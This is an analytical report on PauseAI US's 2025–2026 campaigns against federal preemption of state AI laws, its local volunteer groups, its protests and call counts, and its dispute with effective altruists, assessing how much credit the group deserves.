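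At least one other campaign was far larger. A petition had more than 60,000 signatures by June 17, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025), though this is also the campaigners' own figure. A phone call takes more effort than a signature and may carry more weight with a senator's staff, but the petition had more than 120 signatures for each of the 500 calls. The advocacy group Demand Progress also ran a campaign with two other organisations to track votes and mobilise constituents.

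Elected officials also opposed the ban, including 260 state lawmakers, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. The governors were especially well placed to influence Republican senators because they shared a party and their states stood to lose laws or broadband money. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led their letter to Congress and credited Blackburn with "leading the charge" in the Senate.

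PauseAI US did not sign the coalition's May letter to the House or its June 25 letter to the Senate. Common Sense Media did not list it among the petition's supporters either. Two other groups concerned with AI safety, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, took part in all three efforts. PauseAI US may not have been invited, or its aim of halting frontier AI may have made it an awkward partner for a coalition that said it wanted to foster "responsible innovation."

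Accounts from outside PauseAI US give Republicans most of the credit for the vote. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said support collapsed within the majority party as Republican governors and the conservative House Freedom Caucus came out against the ban. Brown and O'Brien emphasised complaints from governors and state officials of both parties, and also mentioned a group of parents whose children had died as a result of online harms. Neither they nor the Center for AI Safety, which is also concerned about extinction, mentioned PauseAI US. Cruz blamed China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups. His list was hardly fair, but Brown and O'Brien's account of it includes no AI safety organisation.

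PauseAI US deserves credit for speed. It was asking for calls four days before the coalition wrote to the House, and its argument that Congress was offering nothing in place of state law became one of the main arguments against the ban. But many others made the same argument independently, and the forecasters already expected the ban to fail before most of the campaign took place. PauseAI Global described the campaign more modestly than PauseAI US did in its headline, writing that "PauseAI volunteers and others contacted their Senators." Most of the people who contacted senators were not PauseAI volunteers.

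## Local volunteer groups and the second fight over state laws

On April 4, 2025, a month before House Republicans proposed the moratorium, De Simone advertised for volunteers to lead local PauseAI US groups for 5 to 10 hours a week. They would run public events, lobby federal and state officials, and get to know local activists and journalists. PauseAI US also offered a summer internship with similar duties and regular training.

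In its April advertisement, PauseAI US asked for knowledge of AI governance. In September, its *Local Group Leader* (2025) advertised for a leader in Tampa. The job had grown to 5 to 15 hours a week, and the group now wanted experience of grassroots activism instead. That experience was probably more relevant, since a leader spends much of the time recruiting people and finding them something to do.

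### Building a group

In a guide for organisers, PauseAI Global explains how to build a local group. A new leader finds a partner, sets up a group chat and invites friends and colleagues to a specific meeting. The two then hand out flyers, approach climate groups and unions, and ask professors to forward an invitation to their students. The leader meets each newcomer individually and suggests a role, such as writing to newspapers or dealing with congressional offices. The whole group meets for about an hour, between once a week and once a month.

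PauseAI also recommends public sessions where people learn about AI risk and then act straight away, for example by writing a letter. In its sample plan, a group tries to get its representative and both senators to support a treaty publicly. The group aims for ten articles or letters in local newspapers, 50 phone calls and 50 letters to Congress, as well as protests and meetings with congressional staff. Members of Congress have local offices, so volunteers can hold these meetings without travelling to Washington.

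The guide advises organisers to talk to unions about lost jobs and to climate groups about the energy used to train AI. This brings in people who may care little about extinction or a treaty. One American organiser said that passers-by at a petition stall asked whether the petition was for or against AI, and that many signed as soon as they heard it was against. Signatures collected that way are better evidence that people dislike AI than that they want a treaty.

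New York had an active group by early 2025. For the Paris AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments in February, PauseAI NYC invited people to a Sunday protest at the Puck Building in Manhattan, with further protests on the Monday and Tuesday. Its announcement, *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)*, covered deepfakes, biased algorithms and environmental damage as well as catastrophic risks. New York was the only American city among the 18 in PauseAI's *Next International Protest*. The organisers hoped to influence the delegates, but the delegates were unlikely to notice a protest on another continent, so the event was probably more useful for finding local supporters.

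### Groups founded and groups active

There is no known count of local groups for early or mid-2025. PauseAI US advertised for leaders in ten cities, including Seattle, Nashville, Detroit and three cities in Florida. The Tampa vacancy dates from September, so the others may be from about the same time. A vacancy shows only that PauseAI US hoped to start or keep a group in that city.

*Local Group Leader* gives the first actual count, saying PauseAI US was active in 20 cities. It is an undated, AI-generated summary of a similar advertisement on an effective altruism website, and it probably describes late 2025 or early 2026 because it mentions the same 5 to 15 hours as the Tampa advertisement. In April 2026 an attendee at PauseAI US's Washington conference reported about 30 local groups and a target of about 75 by the end of the year.

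PauseAI US gives a larger figure on its donation page: more than 50 groups founded across 25 states. A group stays in that total even if its leader moves away or loses interest. The page's totals were online by May 2026, so roughly two in five groups had stopped operating, unless PauseAI US founded about twenty within weeks of the conference. Closures at that rate would not be surprising, because a group can depend on one volunteer's spare time.

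### Small protests

PauseAI US had promised donors a protest every quarter in 2025. Elmore announced a February 28 protest in San Francisco during an online argument about whether people worried about AI should work for the companies building it. She called the companies "villains" for building superintelligence before it was safe. No turnout figure is known for that protest or the one in New York, and it is unclear whether the group held one every quarter.

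In November 2025, Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* described PauseAI's protests as small and mostly outside AI companies' offices. About 60 people joined a PauseAI protest against Google DeepMind in London in mid-2025, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. They accused the company of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without keeping its promises on risk assessment. PauseAI US did not organise the protest.

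PauseAI US advertised its April 2026 demonstration in Washington as its largest ever. At least sixty people had lobbying meetings around that event, so the 2025 protests probably drew dozens of people at most. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, also reported dozens of people at a March 2026 protest by another group, Stop the AI Race.

### From a web form to software

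PauseAI US was still using its web form when it counted 500 calls from the first preemption fight. Staff had to talk people through several steps to get them on the phone. In July 2025, the group appealed for money to replace the form with software called Muster and admitted that people could get lost at any step.

The form could miss calls, but it could also inflate the count, because the group had no obvious way to confirm that a reported call had taken place or had reached an aide rather than voicemail. Nine supporters gave $6,375 of the $10,000 the group wanted. PauseAI US seems to have bought the software anyway, since its November appeal linked to what looks like a Muster page.

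This makes the group's later figures hard to compare with its earlier ones. In July 2025 it claimed over a thousand calls, and by May 2026 it claimed more than 5,000 calls and emails. Some of the increase may come from better tracking. The new total also includes emails, which take little effort when the group supplies the text. A supporter who writes to a representative and two senators may count three times.

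Even if the total of 5,000 is accurate, it is modest. Fifty groups would match it if each carried out PauseAI Global's sample plan once, producing 2,500 calls and 2,500 letters altogether. The total also includes people who contacted Congress without joining a group.

### Preemption returns in the defence bill

In November 2025 supporters of preemption tried again, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress passes this defence bill every year, so members are under pressure to accept provisions they dislike. News of the plan broke on November 17. The next day PauseAI US announced one-hour online calling sessions for November 19, 20 and 21, because it expected a vote as early as that Friday.

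The instructions were clearer than in May, when the script had callers ask senators to raise a procedural objection. Callers now had to oppose preemption and ask for its complete removal from the NDAA. After contacting their own members of Congress, they were to call key offices on the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, which write the bill.

Others in the summer's coalition moved just as fast. On the day of the first session, The Tech Oversight Project's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025) argued that nothing had changed since the 99–1 vote except that more people had been scammed and more children had died. President Trump backed preemption, calling that month for "one Federal Standard", according to WLF (2026), the blog of the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group.

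On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, who had pushed for the measure, conceded that the NDAA was not the best place for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blamed the measure's supporters for twice trying to remove state laws without offering a meaningful federal standard. That approach had united child-safety groups, Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders and AI safety advocates against them. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* described opposition from state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders and unions.

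Transformer is a friendly source, since the Future of Life Institute funds both its publisher and PauseAI US, but it did not single out PauseAI US for credit. The *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* had described the summer victory as mostly a "higher-level policy push", with PauseAI among the groups that helped by making phone calls. The November fight looks similar. PauseAI US again responded within a day, but no count of the calls from its three sessions is known, and the coalition was much larger than PauseAI US's volunteer base.

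Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* explains that the order cannot override those laws by itself. It directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them, and the Commerce Department to make states with offending laws ineligible for federal broadband funding. Ted Cruz had tried a similar broadband condition in June. The order also tells White House advisers to draft a national law that would leave state rules on child safety in place.

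PauseAI US could do much less about the order than about the NDAA, because there was no vote for callers to influence. The Center for AI Safety thought the year's public battles over state laws had hardened opposition in the industry and the White House. If so, the campaigners' victories in Congress may have made some later safety laws harder to pass.

In March 2026 the White House proposed a national framework, and in June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. The draft would regulate AI nationally and preempt some state laws. This is closer to the trade Elmore had said might be acceptable if Congress could be trusted. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* warned that the draft would stop states from strengthening their rules on frontier AI, while some senior Republicans thought it preempted too little.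 No such law is known to have passed by early December 2026.

### The quarrel with effective altruists

At the end of 2025, Elmore published a long complaint about effective altruists on their own forum. She wrote that they had refused to come to her protests and then dismissed the idea of a pause because the protests were small. In 2024 she had answered their demanding questions for a donation contest and ranked well, but won no prize money. Some donors who read the discussion gave separately. She did not enter in 2025 because her father was dying and she had no time.

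Elmore had a point about the protests, because a new movement usually draws its first crowds from people who already know the issue, and effective altruists knew this one better than almost anyone. She also suspected them of demanding rigour from her so they could avoid considering a pause. Many of them preferred to make AI safer by working inside the companies. In an earlier comment, Elmore had guessed that at best one in ten researchers who tried this would succeed. She had no data to support this, but few of the people taking those jobs could have shown measured results either.

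Still, effective altruists are a small group, and PauseAI US claims to speak for 70% of Americans. If it is right about public opinion, it should be able to draw a crowd to a protest without them.

Elmore also objected that her critics treated a pause as all or nothing. She repeated that moving opinion was useful even without a treaty, and called her approach "a strategy that works at all doses". One commenter agreed that building a large movement would be a big win even without a pause, but asked what the group had won so far and at what cost. The commenter also asked why she was so confident if there were no numbers.

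That was a reasonable question to ask someone trying to raise $1 million. Her post mentioned a flyer with the group's results, but totals of calls and meetings would have answered only part of the question. Turnout at each protest and a list of congressional offices that had changed their position would have helped donors more. A new movement may have few such results to report, but it can at least say in advance what it expects to achieve.

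Other commenters objected to Elmore's tone. She accused one critic of threatening to stop caring about AI risk because she had made him uncomfortable. Another commenter pointed out that the critic had worked with De Simone on a project supporting grassroots lobbying, and suggested Elmore was "shooting at the wrong targets." Elmore told effective altruists who disliked her approach that PauseAI did not need them. One person defended her bluntness as a good way to attract people who were tired of the movement's manners. That may be true, but she was also turning away someone who already agreed with much of her strategy.

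### Sixty volunteers in Washington

The local groups gathered at PauseCon in Washington from April 11 to 14, 2026. Volunteers spent a day learning to lobby, then met congressional staff and protested outside the Capitol. One attendee, who wrote a detailed account, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that also wants to stop the race to superintelligence. The attendee was therefore already sympathetic, but disagreed with PauseAI US less than online arguments had led them to expect.

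De Simone had scheduled meetings for at least sixty people. They were to ask first for a treaty and a public statement about extinction risk. As a more moderate option, they could ask for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bipartisan bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The attendee thought the meetings had gone well, but found the staff hard to read. The attendee visited only the offices of Democrats, who had little influence over committees that Republicans controlled. The protest attracted little attention from passers-by, but it made the volunteers feel part of a movement.

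The local organisers also exchanged methods. One had talked to people queuing at a music festival, and others immediately planned to do the same. Another had followed up with his representative's office for weeks until it gave its support. The attendee does not name the office or say what it agreed to, but totals of calls and meetings leave out this kind of result.

The attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's home the day before PauseCon began raised a different problem for a group that recruits strangers. Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of the movement, argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Vetting does not address her concern about people who hear the message but never apply to volunteer. Mauro Lubrano, who studies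 anti-technology extremism, thought it wrong to blame peaceful groups for such attacks and warned that ignoring people's concerns could feed resentment.

In November 2026 Gates published a survey of grassroots AI safety organisations and urged donors to fund them within weeks, not months, because there was probably little time left to slow AI down. Most of the organisations wrote their own entries, and nobody independently verified the claims.
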